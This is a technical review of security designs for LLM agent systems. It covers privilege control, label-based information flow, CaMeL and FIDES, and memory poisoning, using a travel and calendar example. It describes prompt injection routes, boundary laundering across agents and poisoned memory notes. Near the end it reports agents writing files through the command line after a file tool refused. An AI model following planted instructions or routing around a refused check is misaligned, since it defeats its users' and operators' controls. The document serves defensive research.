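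These tests provide little evidence about the individual protections. Removing attenuation led to one unauthorised effect in one task, and removing approval at the primitive led to none. The tasks rarely depended on either protection, so these results do not show that either is useless. The two wrappers lack parts of the runtime by design, so their scores do not represent commercial products.

A real model chose the actions in another 42 runs. Twelve of these covered maintaining code, operating a customer website, reconciling research sources and analysing data. The website and research tasks included planted instructions. All twelve runs were safe and achieved their goals. The other 30 runs mainly tested convenience by comparing two ways of presenting tools to the model. In each group, 13 of 15 runs were correct in every respect.

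Zhang calls the results descriptive because they come from one model and provider and a small, fixed set of tasks, and are not an estimate of how often agents in general would behave safely. Twelve successes would be weak evidence even from a random sample, because with a true failure rate of 22 per cent, twelve successes in a row would still occur about one time in twenty.

### Rules that follow the whole chain

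The Agent libOS conditions are based on the process making a request. A rule that also considered who had influenced that process could distinguish the user's request from the summariser's. Ji and colleagues, who attacked the door lock, published such a defence, SEAgent, in January 2026. They define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request, and identify five routes to it.

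| Route | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A guest at the laptop tells the travel agent to show the appointments |
| Indirect prompt injection | A hotel review tells the travel agent to pay a stranger |
| Poisoned retrieval | The travel agent looks up a note that an attacker planted in a database |
| Confused deputy | The summariser asks the travel agent for calendar details |
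| Untrusted agent | The summariser uses a sensitive tool itself, without the user having asked for it |

By this definition, even a needless weather lookup counts as an escalation. The minimum is often unknown in advance, so SEAgent instead keeps a graph of how information moves between the user, agents, tools and databases during each request, and searches it for forbidden paths.

The rules use labels that people assign beforehand, sometimes with a model's help. A tool's labels record what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are trustworthy or personal. Agents are labeled either trusted or "unfiltered". Each policy specifies a path, a condition on the labels along it, and whether to allow the action, deny it or ask the user.

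For the confused deputy, the policy denies any path that starts at an unfiltered agent and ends at a tool whose sensitivity is not low, however many agents lie between. When the summariser prompts the travel agent to read the calendar, the graph contains

$$\text{summariser} \to \text{travel agent} \to \text{calendar tool}$$

If the calendar tool has moderate or high sensitivity, SEAgent blocks the call, although the travel agent could otherwise use the tool.

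This is mandatory access control, because agents can't waive the policies. But when a policy requires SEAgent to ask the user, the user can choose to allow the same pattern permanently, and SEAgent gives that exception priority in future. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the action, so an attack whose path nobody foresaw will succeed. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, that a system should refuse whatever nobody has explicitly permitted.

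The graph also shows only that information reached an agent, not whether it caused the agent's next action. Once the summariser has sent its reviews to the travel agent, there is a path from the summariser to the booking tool. If that tool is sensitive, SEAgent would refuse the booking the user wanted. An exception for this path would allow that booking, but it would also allow a booking that the summariser had instigated.

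Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two benchmarks for injected instructions. Against an unprotected agent, attacks succeeded between 7 and 80 per cent of the time on an extended version of InjecAgent, depending on the category, and 39 per cent of the time overall on AgentDojo. None succeeded against SEAgent on either benchmark. In these attacks, untrusted text leads to a sensitive action, which is the general pattern that the policies forbid, so the result mainly shows that the labels and path matching worked. The evidence on the confused deputy is a single case, the attack on the lock.

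SEAgent raised false alarms on 5.13 per cent of ordinary tasks with three or more tools, and on none with one or two. There were two false alarms. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment, which SEAgent treated as a possible injection. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this label would also let planted instructions through.

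The evaluation did not measure false alarms among several cooperating agents, where the rule against confused deputies is most likely to block useful work. Its multi-agent benchmark used simulated tools, so that test left out the labels and policy enforcement and measured task success and running costs.

### Permissions on parts of a calendar

These systems also need a way to state which part of a resource an agent may use. AIOS could share either all of the calendar agent's data or none of it. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) organises resources as trees, like folders on a disk. In a calendar tree, a year contains months and a month contains days. A permission combines a branch with an action. For example, permission to read `Year(2026)::Month(June)` covers all of June 2026, but does not let the agent read July or add events.

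The calendar's developer supplies a function that works out which resources a request needs. AC4A starts with that need, $R_0$, and subtracts the agent's permissions for the same action, $H_1, \ldots, H_n$, one at a time:

$$R_i = R_{i-1} \setminus H_i, \qquad \text{allow only if } R_n = \varnothing$$

If the travel agent asks for 28 June to 3 July, the June permission covers only the three days in June. AC4A therefore refuses the request and shows the user that permission for 1 to 3 July is missing.

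The developer also writes the function that does the subtraction. It may return too much, which makes AC4A refuse some permitted requests but never allow forbidden ones. Sharma and Grossman write that the check is sound as long as this function returns nothing outside the original need. That condition is too weak, because a function that always returned nothing would meet it and would allow every request. The function must also keep every part of the need that the permissions don't cover:

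$$\text{need} \setminus \text{have} \;\subseteq\; \text{remaining} \;\subseteq\; \text{need}$$

The tree determines which permissions a user can grant separately. If it divides the calendar only by date, permission to read June includes the description of the oncology appointment. For the user to share only which days are free, the developer would have to add a separate branch for availability.

A permission also covers branches that the developer adds beneath it later. Sharma and Grossman treat this as an advantage because existing permissions keep working when an application changes. But if the calendar later stores doctors' notes under each day, the travel agent can read the notes for June even though no one decided that it should. The agent's authority grows here because the resource grows, whereas the danger in Agent libOS was that the agent would gain tools.

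AC4A applies the same permissions to web pages by hiding elements the agent may not use, although elements that no rule covers stay visible. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system with a game and a flight booking. The booking agent had permission to read the calendar for June and tried to read July, add an event on 29 June, book a flight and get a credit card number. AC4A blocked each attempt, and the booking went ahead once the user granted permission for that flight. The researchers triggered forbidden requests by hand to show the boundaries, and did not measure how well the system withstands attacks.

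### Why there is no general test for leaks

Before starting the three agents, the user might want to know whether the summariser could ever obtain the right to read the calendar. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no procedure can answer this kind of question for every access-control system.

An access matrix represents a system as a table with a row for each subject, such as an agent, and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. The system also has a fixed set of commands. A command checks whether certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command might let an agent that owns a file give another agent the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that did not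 contain it before.

The proof shows that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape, and rights record the square's symbol, its neighbour and the state of the machine. One command carries out each step, and a command adds a subject when the machine needs more tape. The commands can be written so that a particular right appears only when the machine stops. A procedure that could always predict leaks could then predict whether any program will stop, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

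Particular systems can still be analysed despite this result, and restricted systems can avoid the problem altogether. If agents can't create subjects or objects, the table has a fixed size and only finitely many possible states. AIOS's privilege groups for three fixed agents contain six yes-or-no entries, so there are $2^6 = 64$ states, and a program can check them all. Checking a larger table may take far too long, but the search always ends. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that an algorithm can always answer the question if each command makes only one change. Imitating a tape requires a command that creates a subject and connects it to the others in the same step, which these commands can't do.

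Another useful restriction is attenuation, where an agent can get rights over existing resources only from its parent, only when it starts, and only if the parent has them. If the summariser cannot read the calendar when it starts, neither it nor its descendants ever can. Agent libOS comes close to this, but an operator can also grant rights later, and no analysis of the rules can predict that decision.

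Such an analysis would not detect the confused deputy, because the travel agent uses its own right to read the calendar. The summariser never obtains that right, so the table stays the same.

### Who writes the policy

Someone has to decide what goes into the manifests, labels and trees. The calendar's developer knows which data each function reads, but not why the user is travelling. The user knows why, but not which calls the agent will make. Agent libOS relies on the operator for its task ceilings. SEAgent ideally relies on developers for its labels, and AC4A relies on developers for its mappings and usually on users for permissions.

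Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining the mappings the greatest practical limitation of AC4A. Outsiders can sometimes do this work, as they did when they mapped Outlook's web calendar without Microsoft's help. But a change to the web page can make such a mapping wrong, and it may then block permitted data or expose forbidden data.

A model can also propose permissions. In one AC4A mode, a model suggests missing permissions for the user to approve; in another, the system grants them automatically. Sharma and Grossman warn that injected text could manipulate the model that suggests permissions, and say that the automatic mode offers no security beyond a log. Zhou and Zhang describe a safer approach, Conseca, which derives a policy only from information designated as trusted. For the travel agent, that could include the user's request but not the hotel reviews. The model may still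 misunderstand the request.

The harder problem is that what an agent needs depends on the plan it chooses as it works. One plan might compare June's free days with flight times on the laptop, while another sends the whole calendar to an online planning service. As Zhou and Zhang point out, every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, but the user does not need that plan. The agent should therefore look first for a plan $\pi$ that does the job well enough and whose required permissions $A(\pi)$ are within the current grant $G$:

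$$A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

If it finds none, it can ask the user for more authority or suggest a more modest result. Zhou and Zhang also propose granting limited access for exploration before the agent settles on a plan. The travel agent could first see which weeks in June are free, then ask for details of the days that matter.

Even a good policy can lose its limits when software turns it into credentials. For example, the user might allow the travel agent to email the free days to one colleague, but if the mail service receives only a general permission to send mail, it will accept a message to anyone. According to Zhou and Zhang, a program can check whether the controls allow anything the policy forbids if the policy and the tools' effects are written in a sufficiently restricted language, the description of those effects is complete, and the tools have no unchecked routes. The program can't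 check whether the policy expresses what the user wanted.

Permissions also need to expire. In AC4A they last until someone removes them, so a permission to move one appointment on 14 June can later let the agent delete another on the same day. Permissions that expire after one use would prevent this, but the agent would have to ask for permission more often. If the cheapest flight home lands on 1 July, the travel agent has to ask again before it can read the calendar for that day. Permission for the whole summer would avoid this request, but it would also let a misled agent read every appointment in July and August.

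## Tracking where information came from and where it may go

The travel agent now has a narrow right to read the user's appointments in June, and it uses that right as the user intended. It finds the oncology appointment on 14 June and asks a hosted booking service for a quiet hotel near the cancer clinic. Every check passes because the agent is allowed to read the calendar and call the booking service. Removing either right would prevent this leak of health information, but the agent could then no longer make the booking.

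Information-flow control attaches restrictions to the data instead of the agent. Each text carries a label recording how secret it is and how far the system can trust it, and anything derived from the text inherits the label. The travel agent's own note, "avoid 14 June, oncology", which left the calendar agent's privilege group, would then stay as secret as the calendar entry it came from.

### Combining two labels

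Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Labels are ordered from less to more restricted, written $\sqsubseteq$, and information may move only to places whose label is the same or higher. Any two labels $a$ and $b$ have a join, $a \sqcup b$, which is the least restricted label that is at least as high as both. Data derived from two sources gets the join of their labels. An order in which every two labels have a join and a greatest lower bound is called a lattice.

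Secrecy labels are ordered public $\sqsubseteq$ secret, and integrity (trustworthiness) labels are ordered trusted $\sqsubseteq$ untrusted. Untrusted is the higher label because untrusted data is more restricted. An agent may base any decision on trusted data but must keep untrusted data away from decisions such as payments.

Suppose the travel agent writes, "Hotel Aurora is quiet and close to your appointment on 14 June." It took the appointment from the calendar, which is trusted and secret, and the word "quiet" from a hotel review, which is untrusted and public. Joining each half of the label separately gives

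$$(\text{trusted}, \text{secret}) \sqcup (\text{untrusted}, \text{public}) = (\text{untrusted}, \text{secret}).$$

The message is more restricted than either source. It may not go to the booking service, because it contains the appointment, and it may not trigger a payment, because a stranger helped to write it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes finer labels that name people. One part of each label lists everyone who is allowed to read the text, and the other lists everyone who may have contributed to it. When two texts are combined, the new label lists only the people allowed to read both, along with everyone who may have contributed to either.

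| Text | Who may read it | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | User, calendar agent, travel agent | User |
| Hotel review | Everyone | Reviewer |
| Message built from both | User, calendar agent, travel agent | User, reviewer |

Their system can apply two rules just before each tool call. The first allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows a call that sends text out only if every recipient is permitted to read that text. With only the first rule, the appointment could still leave the laptop, but only when trusted text had led the agent to send it, presumably because the user wanted that. With only the second, a hostile review could still make the travel agent send messages, but they couldn't carry the appointment to an outsider.

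### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the strongest version of this kind of guarantee in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Let $w$ be a history of everything the agents do, $\text{out}_s(w)$ what the summariser sees in that history, and $\text{purge}_c(w)$ the same history with all of the calendar agent's actions deleted. The calendar agent does not interfere with the summariser if, for every possible history,

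$$\text{out}_s(w) = \text{out}_s(\text{purge}_c(w)).$$

The equation means that the summariser sees the same thing whether or not the calendar agent did anything, so no information reaches it from that agent. Swapping the two agents gives the matching guarantee for integrity, that nothing the summariser does, whether by its own design or because of a planted review, changes what the calendar agent sees. Language models' outputs are usually partly random, so the equation has to hold for the probability of each output.

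Useful cooperation breaks this rule. If the travel agent searches only for flights on the user's free days, its requests to the airline's website depend on the user's calendar. Even the timing leaks from a shared model break the rule. Costa and colleagues conclude that enforcing noninterference would essentially forbid an agent from using any publicly visible tool after reading anything secret.

They settle for a weaker property called explicit secrecy. It requires that, across runs in which the agent makes the same calls in the same order, secret data not affect what those calls write where outsiders can see it. It does not cover leaks through the agent's choice of calls. If the travel agent contacts one airline when the user's appointment is medical and another when it isn't, an observer who sees which airline it contacted learns something about the appointment, even if each request contains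 only public text. Noninterference is still possible in some formal designs. LLMbda, which Zhou and Zhang describe, defines how labels pass through conversations and generated code, and has machine-checked proofs of noninterference within its model.

### Why a model's output inherits every label

In an ordinary program, the line `total = fare + tax` shows exactly what the total depends on. A language model computes each token from the whole context, and nobody can tell from the answer which parts of the context mattered. A hotel review can change an answer that never mentions hotels. The safe rule therefore gives the output the join of all the labels in the context:

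$$\ell_{\text{output}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell_n$$

The output then becomes part of the context for the next call, so the label can only rise.

| The travel agent | Label of its context | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the user's request | Trusted, public | Search the web, pay, answer the user |
| Reads the hotel reviews | Untrusted, public | Search the web, answer the user |
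| Reads June's appointments | Untrusted, secret | Answer the user |

After two ordinary reads, the agent can no longer book anything. Costa and colleagues measured how such restrictions affect task completion on AgentDojo, the benchmark for injected instructions, using GPT-4o. Adding label checks to a plain agent cut the share of banking tasks it completed from 98.8 to 37.5 per cent, and the share of Slack messaging tasks from 93.3 to 20 per cent.

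One way to slow the accumulation is to work out which messages influenced an answer, generate the answer again from those messages alone, and give it their lower label. Costa and colleagues mention this but don't use it. Zhang rejects it for Agent libOS, which never drops a label just because the model doesn't seem to have used some part of its context. The other remedies keep the safe rule and control what enters the context.

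### Planning before reading

The simplest remedy is to split the work between two contexts. Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern uses a planning model, which chooses the actions but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no privileged tools. CaMeL, a design from 2025, makes this precise by having the planning model write a program. Suppose the user asks for the best-reviewed hotel on a free weekend in June. From that request and the tool descriptions, the planner might write:

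1. Get the free weekends and store them as `days`.
2. Get the reviews and store them as `reviews`.
3. Have the quarantined model name the best-rated hotel in `reviews`, and store the name as `hotel`.
4. Book `hotel` for the first weekend in `days`.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records that `hotel` depends on `reviews` and checks the policy before making the booking. If a review contains an order to transfer €500 to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and the program has no step that makes a transfer. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data may decide which of the planner's branches the program takes but can't add one. A malicious review can still lead to a bad choice of hotel.

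This protection works only within a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent had a database agent fetch information on job applicants, then had a notification agent send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating and database agents treated the planted text as data and kept to their programs. But the coordinating agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats such a request as its user's instructions. That planner wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to the outside address.

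They call this boundary laundering and prove that it is possible in any such hierarchy with two or more agents and at least one untrusted tool. The proof assumes that, for any two tools an agent has, some request makes the agent call the first and pass the result to the second. If the second "tool" is another agent, that agent receives the result as an instruction. The proof shows that at least one dangerous request exists, but ordinary requests may not be dangerous.

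The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message containing instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and variables containing data, which the planner can refer to but not read. The interpreter refuses any message that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps each variable's labels when the variable passes to the next agent. For example, the travel agent could send the calendar agent the message "add the attached booking" and put the hotel's name in a variable.

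Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks for each model and setting. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
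| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every attack that got past separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The strongest models resisted nearly all these attacks unaided, so the results provide little evidence of a benefit for them. No attack in these tests succeeded against GPT-5.5, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune, because large tests with adaptive attacks have had some success against every frontier model tried. They also ran CaMeL without any policy on where data may go, so the results concern hijacked agents and don't show how well CaMeL keeps data secret.

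Agents complete considerably fewer tasks with CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Moving to multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively. This is partly because the planner has to write code to handle results it has not seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format before the agents could do reasonably well.

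### Hiding only what would raise the label

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner see more. It compares the label of each part of a tool's result with the label of the planner's context. It stores the parts that would raise the context's label in variables and leaves the rest visible. If the travel agent fetches an email, it might see the date, which the mail system supplied, but only a variable name in place of the body. The planner can still pass that variable to a later call. Because the call and each argument have separate labels, a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in its body.

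Sometimes the next step depends on the hidden text, for example if the user asks the agent to book a table whenever a friend's email suggests dinner. The planner can have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the email, and software forces the answer into that form. FIDES adds the type of the answer to its label, with types ordered by how much information they can carry:

$$\text{yes/no} \sqsubseteq \text{choice from a fixed list} \sqsubseteq \text{free text}$$

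A policy may then allow an action based on an untrusted yes-or-no answer, since a single bit is too small to hold an injected instruction. Letting untrusted data influence a protected decision is called endorsement. The matching exception for secrecy is declassification, which lets secret data out.

Even a one-bit answer can determine whether confidential data leaves an organisation. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release. The format of a "yes" doesn't establish that the source had the right to give the approval, so the system has to check that separately.

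Costa and colleagues left these constrained answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks don't need them. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a plain agent, and 21 against FIDES when its policy checks were off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. When there was no attack, FIDES completed a higher percentage of tasks than an agent that simply checked labels.

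| Kind of task | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more than the plain agent with checks, and the lead grew to 16 with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. It did worse on travel, where the policy let many tools run on untrusted input as long as nothing secret leaked. There the checks didn't lower the plain agent's completion rate, while GPT-4o struggled to use the variables correctly. With o1, FIDES reached 68 per cent on travel. Other failures are by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

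Costa and colleagues' result of zero successful attacks depends on how they set up the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, so the initial labels could not miss an attack, but an operator has no list of the fields that attackers will target. They also reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful and excluded some, including those that only altered text without changing the agent's plan or leaking anything. A planted review that makes a summary false would be excluded on those grounds.

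### Releasing one message

Agent libOS keeps every label and leaves exceptions to a person. When data from several sources mixes, the result gets the highest sensitivity and the lowest integrity among them. The operator keeps a register of recipients, such as websites, files and model providers, with the most sensitive data each may receive. An agent can't declare a recipient trustworthy, and by default the system treats unlisted recipients as untrusted. Process $p$ may deliver data $x$ with label $\ell$, derived from sources $V$, to recipient $s$ as part of operation $r$ only if the recorded sources and labels are accurate and

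$$\bigl(\text{clear}(s,\ell) \lor \text{release}(p,x,s,V,\ell)\bigr) \land \text{integrity}(\ell) \succeq \text{minIntegrity}(r).$$

Either the recipient must be cleared for the data or the user must have released it. The data must also be trustworthy enough for the operation. These requirements apply in addition to the six conditions for the operation itself.

Suppose the user wants the clinic's transport service to collect them on 14 June. The service is registered as a recipient that needs approval for medical data. The travel agent drafts a message with the time of the appointment, and the user approves its release. The release covers only that exact message, from that agent to that recipient, until a deadline. If the agent changes a word or the calendar entry changes, the release no longer applies. It also ends once the message is sent, or if a crash leaves it unclear whether the message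 was sent. The appointment itself stays secret, so a second message needs a second release.

The user's approval to release secret data does not make the data trusted, so an operation that requires trusted data still fails if the message includes text from a hotel review. The travel agent also cannot remove a label by passing the appointment to a child agent. The message to the child keeps its labels, and the child needs its own permission to receive such data.

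These releases are narrow enough for the user to judge, but there may be many. An agent that works on a trip for several days keeps every label in its context, so it may need approval even for messages that contain nothing private. Even with this strict rule, Zhang does not claim noninterference for the system.

### A false note that outlives its session

An agent that saves text without its label creates a risk for every later session. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes memory poisoning, the attack that exploits this, with two equations:

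$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

At the start of session $t$, the agent has a task $x_t$ and retrieves context $c_t$ from the memory $M_{t-1}$ that the previous session left. At the end, it updates the memory with what it extracts from the session record $\tau_t$. The attacker adds text once, to something the agent reads in an earlier session, and succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's aim in a later session.

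In the example of the planted review that asks for payment by transfer, the summariser saves its note on Monday and the travel agent retrieves it on Tuesday. A filter on new web content finds nothing on Tuesday because nothing the travel agent reads from the web that day is hostile. The review's text loses its link to its source when it is saved in the note and read later, much as the database entry's text did when the coordinator passed it to another agent in a request.

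For the attack to work, the agent has to save the false item and later act on it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{saved})$$

Some published figures cover only one of these factors, so they are hard to compare. In 2025, an attack called MINJA poisoned agents' memory using only ordinary queries. Its developers claimed that agents saved the attack's text in over 95 per cent of attempts and that the attack achieved its aim in over 70 per cent on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that these tests largely used idealised or controlled settings.

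*MemPoison* (2026) measured how poisoned memory affected ten agents that had no defence. It shifted the answer towards the attacker's target in 55 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the agent. The same agents scored 91 to 97 per cent with clean memory, so general ability offered little protection. Poison that arrived from another agent or in a tool's result worked more often than poison in the user's own input. The hotel note takes both routes, from a web page to the summariser and from the summariser to the travel agent.

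*Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that outside content could also make the commercial assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about the user, which they could use later. Prompt-based defences worked inconsistently across models and against attacks adapted to them.

How an agent manages its memory also affects the risk. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In both, content that an attacker planted in memory during one session influenced later sessions, for every type of attack tested. Hermes was much more vulnerable. At the start of each session, it automatically copies its memory into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, so a poisoned note ends up in the part of the context with the most authority.

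### Labels on stored notes

If the summariser's note kept the label "untrusted", the travel agent's context would become untrusted when it retrieved the note, and the integrity rule would block the transfer. The simplest way to preserve labels is to give everything saved from a session the join of all the labels in it. Zou and colleagues show that this is impractical, because if a session contained a user's preference (trusted, public), a private email (trusted, secret) and a web page (untrusted, public), every note saved from it would be labelled untrusted and secret, even the preference.

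AgentKernel is designed to label each note separately. It divides the conversation into segments of known origin, extracts candidate notes, and works out which segments support each one. It then looks for the least restrictive labels under which the note still has enough support. There can be several such labels for one note. For example, if the hotel's address appears both in a private confirmation email and on the hotel's public website, the email alone supports labeling it trusted and secret, while the website alone supports labeling it untrusted and public. Neither label is less restrictive than the other, so AgentKernel would keep both instead of joining them.

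Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundaries between segments, so that a note is labeled as more trusted than it should be. Even if the segments are divided correctly, the label may be wrong. Suppose the user remarks that Hotel Aurora looks fine, and a planted review tells the agent to remember Aurora as a place the user likes. The agent saves that note because of the review, but the note counts as trusted because the user's remark supports it. Joining the labels of the whole session would have included the review's influence in the note's label.

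AgentKernel also marks retrieved notes as data that the agent must not treat as instructions. A processor can enforce such a mark in hardware, but a language model may follow the marked text anyway. In case it does, AgentKernel also limits the system calls that each tool can make. Those limits would stop a tool from contacting an unknown server, but they would not stop a transfer to the wrong account, because that goes through the bank's usual server.

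Whether the memory design works in practice is unknown. Zou and colleagues argue for its properties from the system's structure, but their paper has no evaluation section, and they leave machine-checked proofs to later work.

### What tracked labels guarantee

A system that tracks labels can guarantee that labelled data does not reach forbidden recipients through the channels it tracks. This protects the user only if the initial labels are correct, no other channel can carry the data, and the exceptions are sound.

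Labels are hard to assign correctly. The examples so far treat the calendar as trusted, but many calendars accept invitations from strangers. An invitation titled "Prepay Hotel Aurora by transfer" would enter the travel agent's context as trusted text unless the calendar agent labelled each entry by its author.

Other channels are easy to find on a laptop. For example, if an agent with a command line copies a labelled note into an ordinary file, another program can read the text without its label. Flow policies in the host operating system's kernel, such as ActPlane's, can cover some of these paths. Tracking also ends when information is delivered, and Zhang notes that Agent libOS can't prevent a trusted recipient from forwarding what it receives.

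Exceptions that are harmless individually can together reveal private information. A policy might let the travel agent send the booking service a yes-or-no answer about the calendar because one bit reveals little. But twenty such answers can distinguish among $2^{20}$, or about a million, possibilities, which is more than enough to identify the date and type of an appointment. To prevent this, the policy would have to count all the answers that reach the same recipient, including those from other agents.

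## Where the check runs and which paths avoid it

Privilege groups, tickets and labels work only if a request reaches the software that applies them. Suppose the user decides that the review summariser may not read the calendar file. The user could put this rule in the summariser's prompt or in middleware, which is code in the agent's own process that inspects each tool call. A separate broker process, like IsolateGPT's hub, could also apply the rule. So could the host operating system's kernel, or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that contains the agent.

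A reference monitor has to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. The four places compare as follows.

| Where the check runs | How an agent could avoid it | Who could tamper with it | Can analysts verify it? | What information it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model doesn't follow the rule | Anyone whose text enters the context | No | Everything in the context |
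| Middleware | Any route other than the inspected tool calls | Other code in the same process | Yes, if the rules are simple and no model judges them | The tool, its arguments and often the user's request |
| Broker | Any route that doesn't pass through the broker | Nobody in the agent's process, if the host separates the two | As for middleware | Sender, recipient and message |
| Host kernel or virtual machine | Operations that the policy doesn't cover | Someone with administrator rights or a kernel flaw | The policy, yes; all of Linux, no | Files, processes and network connections |

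Li and colleagues show in their review of defences that a rule in the prompt can be bypassed or tampered with, and that its effect can't be verified. The model may not follow the rule, other text in the same context, such as a hotel review, can override it, and nobody can work out in advance what a neural network will do with it. Training a model to rank the developer's instructions above other text makes the rule harder to bypass, but it doesn't help with tampering or verification.

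Middleware can use ordinary code to decide whether to allow a tool call. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, supports hooks, which are programs that run before a tool call and can refuse it. A hook on the file-reading tool can compare the requested path with the calendar's path. This check is much less effective for the command line, because the summariser might run a script that it wrote earlier, and nothing in the command `python tidy.py` shows that the script opens the calendar.

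Li and colleagues rate hooks as tamper-proof and impossible to bypass on the path they cover. Zou and colleagues, who designed AgentKernel, argue that any code in the same process can get around them. The two teams assume different adversaries. A model that only outputs text can't change the process's memory, but a plugin can. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), plugins for assistants such as OpenClaw run inside the agent's process and get its full privileges when they load. If the user had installed the third-party summariser as a plugin, it could interfere with the hook meant to restrict it.

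A broker avoids this problem because the host keeps the two processes' memory apart. The broker can read the messages that pass through it, but it has no control over a file that the summariser opens directly. IsolateGPT blocks such access with restrictions that the host operating system enforces.

Every program has to go through the host kernel to open a file, so the kernel can also stop `tidy.py`. But the kernel has no information about why a request was made, so it can't detect a confused deputy.

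Li and colleagues count host sandboxes as verifiable because analysts can check their policies in advance. Anderson's stricter standard would require analysts to examine the whole mechanism, and Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) presents software that turns a written policy into a monitor for the Linux kernel, with a proof that the monitor matches the policy's meaning. This makes a smaller part of the mechanism verifiable, but the rest of the kernel still has to work correctly.

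### What coding agents took from operating systems

Li and colleagues examined which operating-system mechanisms today's coding agents have. They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature. Because they started from the textbooks, they could record protections that agents lack entirely.

| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning | Example |
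|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 11 | Works much as it does in an operating system | Reading files |
| Degraded | 26 | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model or covers only some paths | A path check in the file tool that the command line avoids |
| Altered | 14 | The function exists but behaves differently | A log that the agent can rewrite |
| Missing | 65 | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task |

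They also list nine features that are new to agents, such as tokens, which are both a computing resource and an expense.

Of the eleven intact mechanisms, seven are functions and four are protections: hooks, separate address spaces, virtualisation and sandboxing. All four protections work at the boundary between the agent and the host. Inside the agent, actions have the user's full authority whether they come from the user's request, a web page or a downloaded skill. Li and colleagues compare this to running everything at ring 0, a processor's most privileged level.

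The totals are only a rough guide to the danger. The researchers judged 84 of the mechanisms through their own analysis of documentation and design. The count also gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege boundary.

They tested another 25 mechanisms in thirteen experiments on three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In some runs a script replaced the model, which showed what the surrounding software would block regardless of the model's behavior. In others a real model chose the actions, with five runs for each setting. All three agents used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. The results matched the expected verdict for 16 mechanisms and added detail for seven. The verdict for the other two changed from missing to degraded.

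### Checks on tools and not on processes

The experiments showed that these agents attach checks to individual tools. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even in bypass mode, which turns approvals off, but its command line had no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file from the command line without any attacker involved, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

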